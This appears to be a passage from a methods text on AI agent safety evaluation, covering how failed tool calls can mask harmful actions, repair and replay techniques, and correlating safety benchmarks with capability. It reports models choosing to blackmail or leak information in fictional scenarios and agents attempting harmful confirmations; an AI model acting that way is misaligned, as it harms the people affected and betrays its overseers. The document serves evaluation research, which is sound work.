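Many failures have a single cause that can be fixed. *ToolRobustBench* examines whether correcting the step where the failure began would have made the whole task succeed in each of 98 failed cases.

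| Type of failure | Cases | Repair would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One error | 48 | 48 (100%) |
| One error that caused others | 28 | 23 (82.1%) |
| Several independent errors | 22 | 0 (0%) |
| All | 98 | 71 (72.4%) |

The first row is true almost by definition, because removing a task's only error leaves none. The third is a useful warning, because if an evaluator fixes the missing bracket in a call that also names the wrong tool, the call still fails and the output it would have produced is still not counted. These repairs were hypothetical, and they measure recovered task success, not how many unwanted outputs would have appeared.

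The benchmark also includes two small experiments with new runs of GPT-5.4-mini. When the tools had unfamiliar names, adding the familiar names raised success from 21 of 30 tasks to all 30. When the users' requests were unclear, asking the model to reason step by step about the arguments left success at 21 of 30. This repair had no effect because most of the errors came from choosing the wrong tool, so other repairs that fail may also be targeting the wrong step.

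Repairing a failed tool call can change the model's decision. ToolRobustBench corrects each error toward a known right answer, which is reasonable when measuring success but would hide the model's mistake in a test of judgment. If a model tried to send a confidential file to the wrong person and the call failed, replacing the address with the right one would make it look as if the model had chosen the right recipient.

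The evaluator should therefore repair only what the model has already decided.

| Problem in the call | Possible repair | Risk of changing the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket | Add it | Very low |
| `remind_person` instead of `send_reminder` | Use the only tool that fits | Low |
| Date given as "Fridayish" | Use the coming Friday | Moderate, since the date may determine whether the reminder is redundant |
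| No recipient | None | High, so the outcome stays unknown |

Evaluators can account for outcomes that stay unknown by reporting upper and lower bounds on the rate. Ideally, the person repairing a failed call would not know which model wrote it or whether the action would be appropriate.

If Model B made the same failing call three times, an evaluator working on paper should repair the first attempt and ignore the identical ones that follow. Repairing all three would produce two duplicate reminders that the model would probably never have sent if the first call had worked.

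Rerunning the task with the failed call repaired shows what the agent does once the call works. Starting from the beginning introduces chance differences, so it's better to branch at the failed call. Zhou and colleagues showed that this is feasible by replaying runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash up to the page where the next click would confirm a booking. None of the 3,094 replays diverged from the original run. An evaluator could do the same up to a failed call, then let the call fail in one branch and work in the other.

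A repair should also add nothing to the conversation, because added text can change the model's decision. In one branch of their experiment, they asked the model whether the action on the page should go ahead, and harmful confirmations fell by 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and by 11.5 with it. A note telling the model that someone had corrected its call might also make it more careful, and the evaluator would then underestimate the harm that the failed calls had hidden.

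**Constrained decoding** prevents malformed calls instead of repairing them. A model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step, the software running the model blocks any token that would break the tool's schema, so a completed call is always valid in form. The evaluator can run the same tasks with and without the constraint and compare the inappropriate-output rates.

The constraint can't prevent a server outage or a well-formed call with the wrong content. It can also force actions that the model would not otherwise take. If the settings require a call in every turn, a model that would have replied with a question has to call a tool instead. If a date is required, the model has to write one even when it has no basis for one. The constraint should therefore apply only after the model has started a call, so that the model can still reply in ordinary text or do nothing.

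### Comparing quality with ability across models

If weaker models consistently produce fewer inappropriate outputs than stronger ones, failed actions may be the reason. An evaluator can check for this pattern by correlating models' rates of inappropriate outputs with a measure of their general ability.

The method comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether tests described as safety tests mainly measure ability. The paper combined each model's scores on 12 ability benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one ability score. This score was the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71% for chat models). The paper then calculated the rank correlation between the ability score and the score on each safety benchmark, where higher scores meant safer behavior.

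- A high positive correlation suggests that the benchmark mostly measures ability. MT-Bench, which rates the quality of conversations and which Ren and colleagues classed as an alignment test, had a correlation of 0.79.
- A negative correlation means that abler models score worse. Failed calls could produce this pattern, but so could other causes.
- A correlation near zero means that the benchmark doesn't simply track ability. Ren and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that the benchmark is good.

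Wang and colleagues applied this approach to agents, testing up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of their benchmarks, AgentHarm, scores how much of a malicious task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe.

Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared across three benchmarks. It also had the second-lowest score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and most of its InjecAgent outputs were invalid. Its safety score seems to reflect inability, although Mistral Nemo had the lowest GPQA score and one of the worst safety scores.

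Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and GPQA, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.1. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.4 to 0.5. Removing the two models with the best safety scores, which both score poorly on GPQA, raises the correlation to about 0.45.

Among the first seven models Wang and colleagues tested, AgentHarm safety and the ability to recognize harmless runs in R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with 18 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.62 or more.

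The models aren't independent observations either, because several come from the same developer and probably share training methods. Leaving out one developer at a time changed the correlation from +0.02 to values between −0.22 and +0.39.

Models that can't use tools may also drop out of the comparison. AgentHarm requires tool use, and 3 of the 22 models have no usable score on it. In InjecAgent, more capable models tended to produce more valid outputs (a correlation of 0.55), so excluding invalid outputs removes more results from weaker models. The cases that would best show the effect of failed calls are therefore the most likely to be missing from the comparison.

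A clear negative correlation wouldn't establish the cause. Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would choose to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. More capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. This test didn't require working tool calls, so failed calls can't explain the result. Across 40 models the correlation was weaker, at −0.16, although the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

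Testing more models would make the correlation more precise, but it wouldn't separate execution from judgment. Suppose a more capable model's calls work twice as often as a weaker model's, and its outputs are half as likely to be inappropriate. If both models attempt the same number of calls per task, they produce the same number of inappropriate outputs per task. The correlation across many such models would be zero even though both execution and judgment differed greatly.

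General knowledge is also a poor measure of the ability to use tools. If logs are available, the evaluator can compare each model's rate of inappropriate outputs directly with its execution rate. This comparison only identifies models worth investigating, because more capable models may differ from weaker ones in both rates. To find the cause, the evaluator has to change one model's ability to act, as researchers did when they hid the screen from phone agents. If the models with the lowest execution rates also have the lowest rates of inappropriate outputs, the evaluator can fix the failed calls of one of these models and see whether its rate of inappropriate outputs rises.
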